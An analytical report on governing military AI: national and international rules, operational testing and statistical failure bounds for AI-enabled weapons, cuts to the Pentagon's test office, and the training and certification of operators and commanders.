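Australia published a policy on military AI in March 2026. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, the policy requires uses of AI to be lawful (which includes legal review of weapons under Article 36), to follow values-based principles, and to have proportionate controls. It does not yet define the standard a commander must meet when acting on a machine's advice, so instructors have no agreed level to train commanders to or assess them against.

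The Cove describes a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's software, and a legal adviser who has 30 seconds to respond. Neither built the software or can fully audit it. The commander has to ask within those 90 seconds whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies. Britain's JSP 936 at least requires a senior officer to be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it.

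The article recommends teaching AI-assisted targeting to new officers and at staff college now, before doctrine is finished, on the grounds that courses change even more slowly than doctrine. This reverses the American sequence, in which training has to match a known system. Early teaching could give officers good habits, such as asking where the data came from, but they could not learn from it how often a particular program is wrong.

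NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use, revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, but set no standard for training. JSP 936 mentions that a NATO board has been developing a certification standard for responsible AI, which may eventually add some detail.

### The Political Declaration and the Geneva draft

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes its training clause, under which states should train "personnel who use or approve the use of military AI capabilities". The training should help them understand what the systems can and cannot do, make judgments that fit the context, and reduce the risk of automation bias.

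The clause includes those who approve the use of a system, so it covers the commander whom the American certificate omits. It also covers AI that is not part of a weapon. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it sets up no body to check whether anyone has run a training course.

States are negotiating on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, such as blinding lasers. The draft text of May 2025 would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". A state could do this with training, but it could also redesign a display or slow down the firing procedure. The words "as much as possible" would make it hard to show that any state had done too little.

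The negotiators were due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. They work by consensus, so a single government can block the text. Even if states turn the draft into a protocol, it will bind only those that accept it, and it will take effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it.

Both clauses mention automation bias but not algorithm aversion, although Kahn and her co-authors argue that rejecting good advice can do as much harm. An instructor who followed the clauses literally might teach operators to doubt the machine and count every additional rejection of its advice as a success. The British recommendation that users calibrate their trust is better because it covers both trusting the machine too much and trusting it too little.

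### The framework that the White House withdrew

For about 20 months, the United States had another set of rules that could apply to software Directive 3000.09 did not cover. In October 2024, President Biden issued a memorandum on AI in national security, with a framework for government agencies. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the framework banned certain uses of AI, identified others as high-impact, and set minimum practices for managing their risks. For some uses, agencies had to both assess the risks and train people.

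This mattered for targeting software, which can be part of a national security system without being a weapon. The framework therefore offered a way to require assessment and training where the directive largely does not apply. But it was only presidential policy, so the next president could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

President Trump issued NSPM-11 in June 2026. The order gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop standard methods for testing AI and a joint strategy for managing its risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). It set the same early October deadline for a training curriculum but did not tie the training to approval.

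### The current rules compared

| Rule | Who must be trained | Who certifies them | Can officials refuse fielding for lack of training? | Does it cover targeting software? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Operators and commanders | The service certifies operators; nobody certifies commanders | Yes, if the weapon needs senior review | Largely not | Yes, within the Pentagon |
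| UK JSP 936 (2024) | All staff who work with AI | No certificate; each organisation judges competence | Not expressly, though approvers can refuse over risk | Yes | The "must" clauses do, but teams can tailor them |
| Australian AI policy (2026) | Its three main requirements name nobody | No certifier named | No express power | Yes, as part of AI in defence generally | Yes, within Australian defence |
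| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | Nobody named | Nobody | No | Yes, as part of AI in general | As a political commitment only |
| Political Declaration (2023) | People who use AI or approve its use | Nobody | No | Yes | No |
| Geneva draft (May 2025) | The clause on automation bias names nobody | Nobody | No | No, only autonomous weapons | No |

The rules with the widest coverage generally require the least. Governments may find it easier to accept a firm condition when it applies to only a few unusual weapons. A firm condition on all military AI would affect thousands of people who use it for planning, supply and office work, most of whom do not need a weapon operator's exam.

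### A hard condition or the commander's decision

If training were a strict condition of approval, nobody could operate a weapon in combat before passing a prescribed test, and an official outside the service could block its fielding if too few people had passed. The alternative is to give commanders the weapon and the testers' findings and let them decide who is ready.

The hard condition also helps during development. Training tends to come late in a programme, when money and time are short, so it is easy to cut. If the weapon cannot enter service without qualified crews, the programme's managers have a reason to pay for the course early. Commanders cannot create this incentive because they get involved only once the weapon reaches them, when they can either use it with the crews they have or not use it.

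Commanders also lack information about the software. A battalion commander can tell when a gunner is slow or careless, but won't know that the software confuses two kinds of vehicle at dusk unless someone passes on the test results. And a commander who badly needs the weapon is likely to be lenient in judging whether the crew is ready.

Soldiers can also die if a defensive weapon sits in a depot while its operators wait for places on a course. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the American counter-drone task force as saying that the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". Supervised defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review, so the officials' check on training does not delay them, but requiring training before any weapon is approved might. Commanders also know things that instructors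 at a training school do not, such as which villages lie near the battery and how tired the crew is.

Applying the condition to each crew instead of the whole fleet would avoid much of the delay. Suppose a brigade has 20 launchers that need two operators each, and the school can qualify eight people every two weeks. If the brigade cannot use any launcher until all 40 operators have passed, it waits ten weeks. If it can use each launcher as soon as that launcher's crew has passed, it has four working after two weeks. Waiting for all the crews adds little safety, provided that nobody without a certificate operates the remaining launchers. Directive 3000.09 seems to permit either approach.

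A more serious objection is that training might not improve judgment. If a course does not make operators better at rejecting false targets, requiring it delays the weapon without protecting anyone. This is a good reason to base approval on operators' performance instead of their hours of training. For example, approval could require operators to reject nine out of ten false targets in a realistic trial, whether they trained for two days or two weeks.

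Such a trial has to include enough false targets to be informative. An operator who rejects 80% of false targets on average has about a 38% chance of rejecting at least nine out of ten, but only about a 5% chance of rejecting at least 45 out of 50. The trial also has to require operators to accept most of the real targets, because otherwise someone could pass by rejecting everything.

The case for a strict condition is strongest when the approval relied on a person stepping in to stop mistakes, as with a supervised gun. If that person cannot do it, the weapon lacks a safeguard that officials assumed it had when they approved it. For a munition that searches for targets by itself after launch, the condition should apply to whoever chooses the area and the time, including a commander. In either case, commanders need an exception for emergencies. They could give a named soldier without a certificate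 written permission to operate the weapon for a few days, and report it afterwards.

The rewrite of the American directive could tighten or loosen the training condition. According to Small Wars Journal's (2026) summary of NSPM-11, the directive's yearly reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. That might mean more discretion for commanders, but it is also compatible with requiring them to pass a test.

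Targeting software may have no single moment of fielding, and a headquarters can add users to a program that has been running for years, so the training condition needs to apply at a different point. The simplest check would be for an administrator to refuse an account to anyone without a current certificate for that program. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor JSP 936 requires this.

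## Testing the system with the people who will use it

Officials can make training a condition of approval only if somebody has found out what the weapon does when trained people use it. To find out, testers usually check the software and hardware, then run developmental tests, and finally operational tests.

### The order of testing

Testers call the first stage verification and validation. In verification, they check whether the system matches its specification, and in validation, they check whether it does its job. Engineers testing a loitering munition that searches a valley for armoured vehicles might confirm that the abort command works in every mode and that the munition breaks off its attack if a sensor fails. The Department of Defense also requires repeated cybersecurity tests at this stage.

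In developmental tests, engineers measure what the system can do and look for faults while these are still cheap to fix. If the system contains a learned model, they need pictures that developers did not use to train it. Developers and testers share one such set. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires a second set that testers never show to the developers. Otherwise the developers could adjust the model until it did well on those pictures, and it might still fail on others.

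In operational tests, soldiers like those who will use the weapon operate it while other soldiers play an enemy who adapts. On the first day, the mock enemy might park its tanks in the open. By the third day, it might have noticed what the weapon attacks and started covering the tanks with nets, setting out heated decoys and jamming the navigation signal. A fixed set of targets would not show how the weapon and its crew cope with these changes.

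The stages increasingly overlap. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for involving testers from the beginning, because developers keep changing a learned model. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for changing the Pentagon's testing policies, including involving testers earlier, testing in repeated rounds, and continuing to get input from users. The department agreed fully with seven, agreed partly with five, and rejected one. As of March 2026, it planned to revise the policies by the end of the year, according to GAO.

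Combining test stages saves time, but it can mix results from the manufacturer's engineers with those from ordinary crews, or results from before a model was retrained with those from after.

### What Section 3 of the directive requires

Section 3 of Directive 3000.09 applies to every weapon the directive covers, regardless of how the service buys it or whether the Pentagon's central test office oversees it. Besides the three stages, the section requires an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", behaviour that nobody programmed and that arises when parts of a system interact. For example, two munitions that each steer away from the other's target might push each other out of the area their commander chose.

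Since testers cannot set a pass mark for behaviour nobody expects, they can instead run the system in many varied situations, record everything, and investigate whatever the designers cannot explain. The testing manual suggests techniques such as fuzz testing, in which a program feeds random and unexpected inputs to the software, and differential testing, in which testers give the same input to two similar programs and investigate any difference in their outputs.

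For systems with AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy with new data, though the directive sets no specific time limit. In a convincing demonstration, testers would give the engineers a decoy they had not seen before and time the whole process, from collecting pictures of it to loading corrected software onto the last launcher. If retraining takes one night but delivery takes two months, the enemy can use the decoy for two months. The corrected software also needs testing.

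The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, but gives no figure for an acceptable level. It adds that minimising failures does not mean never attacking anything. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

### Measuring the machine and the crew together

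When a weapon needs an operator's judgment, its error rate in the field depends on both the machine and the operator, because the operator stops some of the machine's mistakes and adds others. Testers therefore need at least five measures of the two together: attacks on the wrong objects, missed threats, decision time, wrong machine outputs that the operator caught, and correct outputs that the operator rejected.

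Suppose an air-defence battery tracks 200 hostile drones and 800 harmless objects in a trial. Its software flags 190 of the drones and 40 of the harmless objects. One crew checks each flag, and another approves them all.

| Measure | Crew that checks | Crew that approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless objects attacked | 10 | 40 |
| Drones missed | 29 | 10 |
| Wrong flags caught | 30 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
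| Correct flags rejected | 19 of 190 | 0 of 190 |

The software classified 95% of the objects correctly in both cases, so a report giving only its accuracy would hide the difference between the crews. The crew that checks prevents 30 wrong attacks but lets 19 more drones through. That is probably better beside a civilian air route but could be worse for a base under heavy attack. Testers can give these numbers to commanders, who have to make that choice.

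Average decision times can mislead testers because they don't show how often a crew decides too late. If a drone arrives 20 seconds after the software flags it, a crew that takes 14 seconds on average may still need more than 20 seconds in one case out of ten. That crew would lose a tenth of its chances to shoot, and testers should count those drones as missed.

The Department of Defense's testing manual requires testers to evaluate how often the system performs its tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, and how quickly it responds. They must also evaluate how well users can predict its actions and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The manual covers users' confidence in the system but does not specifically require testers to measure how often users reject correct outputs, so testers could follow it closely and still overlook algorithm aversion.

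Workload also matters, because an operator who can check ten flags an hour may not manage a hundred. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) observes in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that surveys are often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue and frustration. But operators who approve everything may well report that the work is easy, so testers should compare the survey answers with what the operators did.

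Accurate software makes it harder to test how well a crew catches errors. If the software is wrong once in 100 outputs, a crew that handles 200 will see about two errors, which is too few to measure its performance. Testers can insert false outputs, but a crew that sees one every few minutes will soon become suspicious and perform better than it would after a quiet month. It makes sense to run both a short trial with many inserted errors and a long one with very few.

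### What a trial without failures proves

Suppose the munition completes 300 trials without attacking a wrong target. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers commonly look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound:

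p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Three hundred trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%. If the army used the munition 2,000 times, a 1% failure rate would mean about 20 attacks on wrong targets. The true rate could be far lower, but the trials cannot show that. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise that upper limit to about 1.6%.

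Few programmes can afford 30,000 live trials of an explosive weapon. An official who wants assurance that the weapon will fail no more than once in 10,000 uses will need either other evidence, such as an analysis of how the software works, or a safeguard that stops most failures before they cause harm.

Even these bounds are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Suppose testers carried out the 300 trials as 30 flights on each of ten days, and the munition fails only in certain light or dust conditions that last all day. All the flights on a given day would then succeed or fail together, so the testers would in effect have only ten trials. Ten days without a failure would rule out only the possibility that such conditions occur on more than about 26% of days.

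Trials may also leave out conditions that are common in war. Suppose the munition never fails in open desert, where all 300 trials took place, but attacks a wrong target in one in five flights over farmland. If a tenth of its wartime flights are over farmland, it will fail in 2% of all flights, twice the bound. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Army had set up its Patriots for heavy missile attacks in 2003, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft.

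The assumption is even less reliable against an enemy, who will look for conditions in which the weapon fails and create them as often as possible. A decoy that fools the software in one trial out of 500 is a small problem until the enemy builds 10,000 of them. The munitions all carry the same software, so they will all make the same mistake.

The Pentagon's guidebook similarly warns that it is hard to generalise from particular tests of learned models in general. This is because the models' outputs can change sharply after a small change in the input, and the models have too many internal settings to test exhaustively.

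### What simulation can add

Simulation lets testers run thousands of cases, rerun one with only the weather changed, and try situations that would be too dangerous to stage. DOT&E says a simulator made adequate testing of the F-35 fighter possible because it could reproduce dense enemy defences that no open-air range could.

If a system completes 30,000 simulator runs without a failure, failures are rare in the simulator, but not necessarily in the field. If the simulator's programmers gave every tractor the wrong heat signature, every run contains that error, and more runs won't reveal it. Testers have to use the simulator to predict the results of live trials and then check those predictions against what happens, especially in the conditions that matter most.

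Models of enemy weapons are a particular weakness. Rival states are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated, detailed models of them, according to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated.

Including crews also limits how many cases a simulation can cover. Software alone can run through 30,000 cases overnight, but a crew that spends ten minutes on each would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Testers could use the software-only runs to search for cases where the software fails, then put crews through a few hundred of the worst in a realistic simulator and repeat some of those on a live range.

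### Turning results into permitted conditions of use

A commander who receives a 400-page test report still needs to know whether to launch the munition this evening. The results therefore have to become a short written statement of where, when and against what the crew may use it. For the munition, hypothetical results might lead to these entries:

| Condition | Test result | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
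| Open desert, daylight | No wrong attacks in 300 trials | May search for armoured vehicles by itself |
| Open desert, dusk | No wrong attacks in 60 trials, so the bound is about 5% | An operator must confirm each target |
| Farmland at harvest time | Attacked farm machinery in 6 of 40 trials | An operator must select each target |
| Navigation jamming | Left its area in 2 of 50 trials | None until engineers fix the fault |
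| Snow | No trials | None |

The last entry is the easiest to omit, because a test report usually describes the tests that took place. If the statement does not mention snow, a commander may assume that snow is harmless. The statement should also name the targets. A munition that recognises one type of armoured personnel carrier may also attack an ambulance built on the same chassis, and the crew should know whether anyone has tested for this. The statement should also give the software version and say what training the trial crews had, because the results apply to that combination.

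Crews have to be able to recognise the conditions that limit the system's use. They can follow "not after sunset", but they can follow a limit on image contrast only if the screen displays the contrast. The operators' course also draws on these limits.

No programme can test every combination of conditions. Five conditions with three settings each, such as clear, hazy or dusty air, produce 243 combinations, and running each 300 times would take 72,900 trials. The testing manual recommends combinatorial methods, which can cover every pair of settings in about a dozen well-chosen combinations but may miss a failure that occurs only when three settings combine. A cautious statement would forbid using the system in untested combinations of conditions that each cause trouble alone.

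The manual requires most of the information needed to write instructions for the crew. Testers must define the conditions in which forces will use the system and gather evidence across all of them. The test strategy must include a "model card", a short document recording what a model can do, how well it performed and where it is weak. However, the manual does not clearly require anyone to turn the card into those instructions.

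### What the Pentagon's test office has found

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after weapons such as the M16 rifle failed in combat. The services run the operational tests. DOT&E approves the test plans for major programmes, judges the results independently, and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

DOT&E doubted the Pentagon's ability to test AI even before the office lost staff. In its January 2025 annual report, it found that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against new technologies, including AI, according to *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025). In its next report, published in March 2026, DOT&E describes several of the same needs. It wants a credible simulated range for autonomous systems, stand-ins for enemy drones that testers can keep up to date, and more people with the software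 and data skills to quantify the risks of AI-enabled systems.

The rules for testing have gaps too. The Pentagon's main public manual on operational tests of AI, from 2024, concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples, the most mature area. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test methods for them mature. The manual therefore has no procedure for testing a language model that a military service puts into targeting software.

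### Cuts to the office

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by almost 80%, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, although the May 2025 posts in a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to only 89. Authorised civilian posts had risen to 45 by January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganisation abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies.

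The Pentagon's 2026 budget request then proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, which mentions no separate reason for the request. It is unclear how much this overlaps with the earlier cut.

In his memo, Hegseth justified the 2025 reorganisation by citing "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, Breaking Defense reported. He expected to save $300 million a year. In November 2025 he argued more generally: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon would accept more flawed purchases so that troops would not have to wait for weapons they needed.

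That can be a sensible trade-off for a radio, since troops will probably notice a bad one and complain. It is harder to defend for a weapon that selects its own targets, because the first sign of a flaw may be an attack on the wrong people. The saving is also small, about 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion the Pentagon requested for 2027.

GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to oversee, some in fields they did not know. When the office's contractor had to stop work, staff lost access to test data for about two months. The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others.

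The cuts may affect autonomous weapons more than these totals suggest, because the services can develop them through a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such efforts, Military Times reports. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid tests that the law requires of major programmes. GAO's audit identified no weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault because of the cuts, but this is only slightly reassuring, since the risk it describes is of undocumented faults.

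The public can now see less of the evidence. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. An official said that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable for new reports, but anyone could have copied the old ones years ago. The watchdog group POGO found the files still on the Pentagon's site in mid-August and published its own archive. It argues that the removal breaks federal laws requiring that an unclassified annual report be written and published online.

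The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Coons and Reed (2026), would make the office's director responsible for ensuring realistic tests of the autonomous weapons and AI it covers, including those outside the office's current oversight, and adequate training for operators and commanders. The Senate committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill adopts much of this text. The office, which had 45 civilian posts in January, would need many more people to do this work, or would have to rely on the services' own assurances for most small drones.

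## Training and certifying operators and commanders

Testers write their reports mainly for engineers and officials, but an operator needs to know what a failure looks like on the screen and what to do about it in the next few seconds. Much of the work of designing a course is turning test reports into that guidance.

### From a test result to a lesson

Instructors can build a lesson in five steps. They name a way the system fails, describe a sign of it that an operator can see, state the right response, have trainees rehearse it, and test them on it.

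Instructors can start with the causes of failure in the Department of Defense's directive, which include jamming, decoys, spoofing (feeding the system false signals) and tampering in the supply chain. The department also requires operators and commanders to understand limits that result from an enemy's actions, so a course that covers only weather and breakdowns is incomplete.

Suppose an army has a drone whose image classifier flags armoured vehicles, and an operator decides whether to attack each one. In clear air, testers found that 4 flags in 100 were wrong. They got much worse results in dust and against decoys, and an instructor might turn these into two lessons:

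| Step | Dust | Decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 25 flags in 100 are wrong, mostly lorries | The classifier flags 70 of every 100 heated plywood tanks |
| Visible sign | The label flickers between "tank" and "lorry" | The label is steady, but the vehicle has left no tracks and its heat comes from one spot |
| Response | Reject the target and look again when the dust clears | Ask for a second sensor or earlier pictures, and do not attack without them |
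| Rehearsal | Simulated flights in which dust rises partway through | Simulated columns that mix real tanks with decoys |
| Examination | New recordings at full speed, with right and wrong flags | Decoy designs the trainees have not seen, marked separately |

The sign that a flag may be wrong is usually the hardest part. The classifier's own confidence score is a poor choice, because a learned model can be confident and wrong. Testers should measure how well any proposed sign works before anyone teaches it. Suppose they record 200 flags in dust, of which 50 are wrong, and the label flickers on 40 of the wrong flags and 30 of the right ones. An operator who rejects every flickering label will prevent 40 of the 50 wrong attacks and give up 30 of the 150 correct ones. Of the 130 flags that remain, 10 are wrong, or about 8%.

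Even an operator who follows the lesson perfectly will be wrong twice as often in dust as in clear air. Better teaching can't lower the error rate in dust any further, because the remaining ten errors occur without the flicker that operators are taught to notice. If an 8% error rate is too high, the army needs a better warning sign, a better classifier or a ban on using the classifier in dust.

The enemy can also learn that operators are taught to recognize decoys by their lack of tracks. Once the enemy starts driving a tractor up to each plywood tank to leave tracks, this lesson becomes harmful, because operators will take the tracks as proof that the tank is real.

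Some failures give the operator no sign. For example, a false navigation signal might shift the drone's position by a kilometre while the map on the screen looks normal. Instructors should still put such failures on the list and mark them as undetectable, because whoever approves the system may assume that the operator will catch them.

A response has to be an action the operator has the time and authority to take, so "Beware of decoys" does not qualify. Trainees also need to rehearse the response, because they may know it and still fail to carry it out under pressure. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) describes how Boeing used flight-control software to make the 737 Max handle like older 737s, partly to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots. A faulty sensor reading could make this software push the nose down repeatedly. After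 a Lion Air crash killed 189 people in October 2018, Boeing sent airlines a written procedure for the fault. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 Max crashed the following March after the same kind of sensor error. The paper attributes the crashes to misplaced trust in the software, but the second crash also suggests that a written procedure was not enough.

The examination needs to grade each type of failure separately. If 5 of the 50 flags in a test are decoys, a trainee can attack all five and still score 90% overall.

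### What each role needs to know

The operator of the imaginary drone needs to know the signs and responses in the table. The commander who authorises its use decides which valley to search, at what hour and with how many crews, and so needs to know the error rates for each condition. If dust is forecast by noon, the commander should know that about one flag in four will then be wrong, or about one in thirteen with a well-trained crew. Commanders also need to understand that ordering more attacks an hour than the crew can check effectively forces the crew to stop checking.

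A legal adviser has to be able to read a test table, to check for example whether the trial included buses or only lorries and whether anyone tested the classifier in a town. The adviser can manage without being able to recognise a flickering label, but also needs the conditions that lawyers attached when they reviewed the weapon, because the commander may never have seen them.

A scratched lens, a replacement camera or a software update can change the error rate without visibly changing how the drone flies. Maintainers should know which of these changes to report to the crew and the testers, and how to save the logs after something goes wrong. Christianson and his co-authors want training to include a way for operators to send feedback into the software, and in many units a maintainer would presumably pass it on.

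The US Army has created a similar job, the robotics technician. In *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation*, Tucker (2026) reports that the Special Forces' training chief thinks battlefield autonomy demands more than drone pilots and mechanics. Constant adaptation is probably necessary against an enemy who also adapts. But when a technician changes a drone, the crew's earlier training may no longer be correct, so part of the job should be telling the crew what has changed.

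### Four kinds of training

General AI courses can build useful habits but cannot teach how a particular launcher fails. The Army's AI 201 course, according to DVIDS's *AI education enhances workforce productivity*, covers seven skills, including deciding which parts of a task to give to AI. It also encourages soldiers to make a habit of using AI. That is reasonable advice for office work, but frequent use without practice at catching errors could produce automation bias in someone who approves targets.

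Instruction on a specific system supplies the missing facts, such as the error rate in dust for the software version the crew will use. But trainees who can repeat these facts in a classroom may still ignore them in the field.

In a simulator, instructors can plant faults and see how trainees respond. An operator might meet a hundred dust errors in a week, possibly more than in years of service. But planted faults have the same drawbacks as in testing, because someone must already have discovered them and trainees who expect them look harder than usual. The simulated dust must also affect the label as real dust does, or trainees will learn to rely on a sign that doesn't appear in the field.

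Team exercises can expose problems that no one can practise alone. For example, an operator may notice the flicker and reject the target, but an artillery battery that received the same flag may still fire because nobody told it about the rejection. Exercises give little information about individual skill, though, because a two-day exercise may contain only three or four software errors, and a crew could catch them all by luck.

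Christianson and his co-authors argue that operators should learn about their own trust in the machine as well as its limits. They cite research that found drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front. Similarly, a crew told that its software has passed months of tests might check it less. The three authors are confident that people who know about this tendency correct for it, but they rely largely on road-safety research, and a driver faces different pressures from a soldier choosing targets.

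### What a certificate should establish

An operator's certificate is useful to a commander only if it shows what the operator had to do to earn it, who judged whether they had done it, when it expires, and what would cancel it. The Pentagon's directive requires the services to certify operators but leaves these terms to them.

Certification should be based on performance with a named system. A good certificate might authorize a sergeant to operate version 4 of the classifier by day, in clear air or dust, until 30 June. A commander cannot tell from course completion alone whether the sergeant can operate the system well in those conditions.

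The assessor should preferably be neither the instructor, whose own work is also being judged, nor a member of the unit, which may be short of operators and so have a reason to pass weak candidates. Small forces will sometimes have only these people available, but they could still have an outsider choose the test cases and mark a sample of the recordings.

Certificates need an expiry date because skills fade, and they need to lapse earlier if software changes make the training incorrect. Retesting need not take much time. A brigade that gives each of its 40 operators a two-hour test every six months would use 160 operator-hours a year.

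A failed spot check or a long absence should suspend an operator's certificate until they pass again. But if officers treat suspension as a punishment, operators will hide their near misses, and instructors will lose their best source of new lessons.

Military aircrew train throughout the year, and their superiors evaluate them continuously in their daily work, according to Christianson and his co-authors. They want the same for people who operate AI, with the operator monitored as well as the software. This monitoring could be fairly simple. For example, if a log shows that an operator has approved 200 flags in a row after two seconds each, somebody should find out why. Christianson and his co-authors also recommend using a new AI system in training and exercises before fully certifying it, so that operators become familiar with it and faults appear early.

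### The Marine Corps' drone certificates

One of the most detailed public training schemes is for small drones. The Marine Corps' *Approved Training Requirements for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, issued in late December 2025, set up six pilot courses and eight certificates. The Corps was hurrying because it had started to receive attack drones such as the Neros Archer, which a pilot flies using video goggles, and the Pentagon planned to field over $1 billion worth of attack drones across the services from March 2026.

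| Certificate | Required beforehand | Course | What the holder may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic drone operator | An online module and 20 hours in a simulator | 80 hours | Fly unarmed missions |
| Attack drone operator | The basic certificate | 120 hours | Use armed drones |
| Payload specialist | Nothing | 40 hours | Arm the drones |
| Attack drone leader | The rank of sergeant or above | 16 hours | Plan how a unit uses attack drones |
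| Attack drone instructor | The attack operator and payload certificates, 100 hours in a simulator and 25 of live flight | 80 hours | Teach and certify operators and leaders |

The other three certificates are for people who teach payload specialists or train instructors.

The leader's certificate goes further than the Pentagon's directive, which requires only operators to be certified. The 16 hours of training cover the threat, what the drones can do, and how to coordinate them with artillery and troop movements. A leader does not have to qualify as an operator first, and the Corps did not state that an officer who orders a strike must hold the certificate.

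For most of these certificates, the published standard is completing the course under a certified instructor with approved material, and the Corps gave no pass mark. Instructors certify the people they teach. The Corps also allowed regional training centres to certify Marines against performance checklists, which is closer to an examination, but the passage allowing this is mainly about Marines who already had relevant skills. The announcement sets no expiry date for certificates and no rule for withdrawing them, although the training manuals it cites may do so. The Corps's earlier *Guidance for the Fielding of the Neros Archer* did require operators to hold a current medical form.

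The Marine Corps enters certificates in a central database but acknowledged that it had no service-wide system for tracking simulator and flight hours. Units record those hours in each Marine's file. To find out whether pilots with 60 simulator hours perform better than pilots with 20, an analyst would have to collect the files unit by unit.

Most of the training is also in flying. Trainees practise in a simulator mode without automatic stabilisation. The 1st Marine Division's *Attack Drone Operators Course* lasts 15 days at Camp Pendleton in California, and students split a typical day between the classroom, the simulator and live flights. This training suits a drone whose pilot finds the target and steers into it. Such a drone gives the pilot little reason to practise rejecting wrong suggestions from software, but that skill will matter more as the Corps buys drones with more autonomy.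 The Corps expects to add training for other types of drone as they arrive, but it designed these first courses to teach basic skills that apply to any model, so teaching pilots how a particular classifier fails would require a further course.

The Marine Corps gave itself until 1 July 2026 to turn the five main courses into formal programmes. On 2 July it announced a new Robotics Integration Group at Twentynine Palms, California, to standardise drone courses and instructor qualifications, and promised that details of approved curricula would follow (Marine Corps, 2026). The group was still recruiting, and the advertised posts included an electronic-warfare specialist and an intelligence officer who would play the enemy while colleagues wrote the curriculum. Those two posts were promising because people in them are likely to think of jamming and deception before a flying instructor does.

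Other countries' courses are harder to compare. British policy requires people to be competent but lets each organisation decide when they meet that standard. Ukraine has trained drone pilots in military, commercial and volunteer-run schools during the war, and its instructors can learn from combat every day. Neither country seems to have published results on how well its graduates judge targets that software proposes.

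### Accrediting models and training their users

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and drone imagery for the American government and manages the development of Maven's AI models. It has separate programmes for AI models and for the people who use them.

In August 2024, NGA announced a pilot program to accredit computer-vision models and set a government standard for judging how robust and reliable they are (DefenseScoop, 2024). According to NGA, accreditation also identifies areas for improvement. Instructors could use these findings to start their list of failures. But accreditation does not test users, who may still accept an accredited model's mistakes.

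The NGA's GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT) has one version for developers, which began in April 2024, and one for users, which began in May. In the final exercise, described in DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly*, students join a team investigating concerns about a model and work through three rounds, each with an unexpected turn. This is better practice than a lecture on principles, because students have to make decisions with incomplete information. However, the exercise covers AI in general rather than the model an analyst will use.

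In June 2024 the agency required the course only for staff of its data and digital innovation directorate. Others could take it voluntarily, with priority for those who worked most directly with AI. Officials planned to turn it into a formal certification and to let other organisations run their own accredited versions. The agency does not appear to have published enrolments, pass rates or any measure of whether graduates catch more errors.

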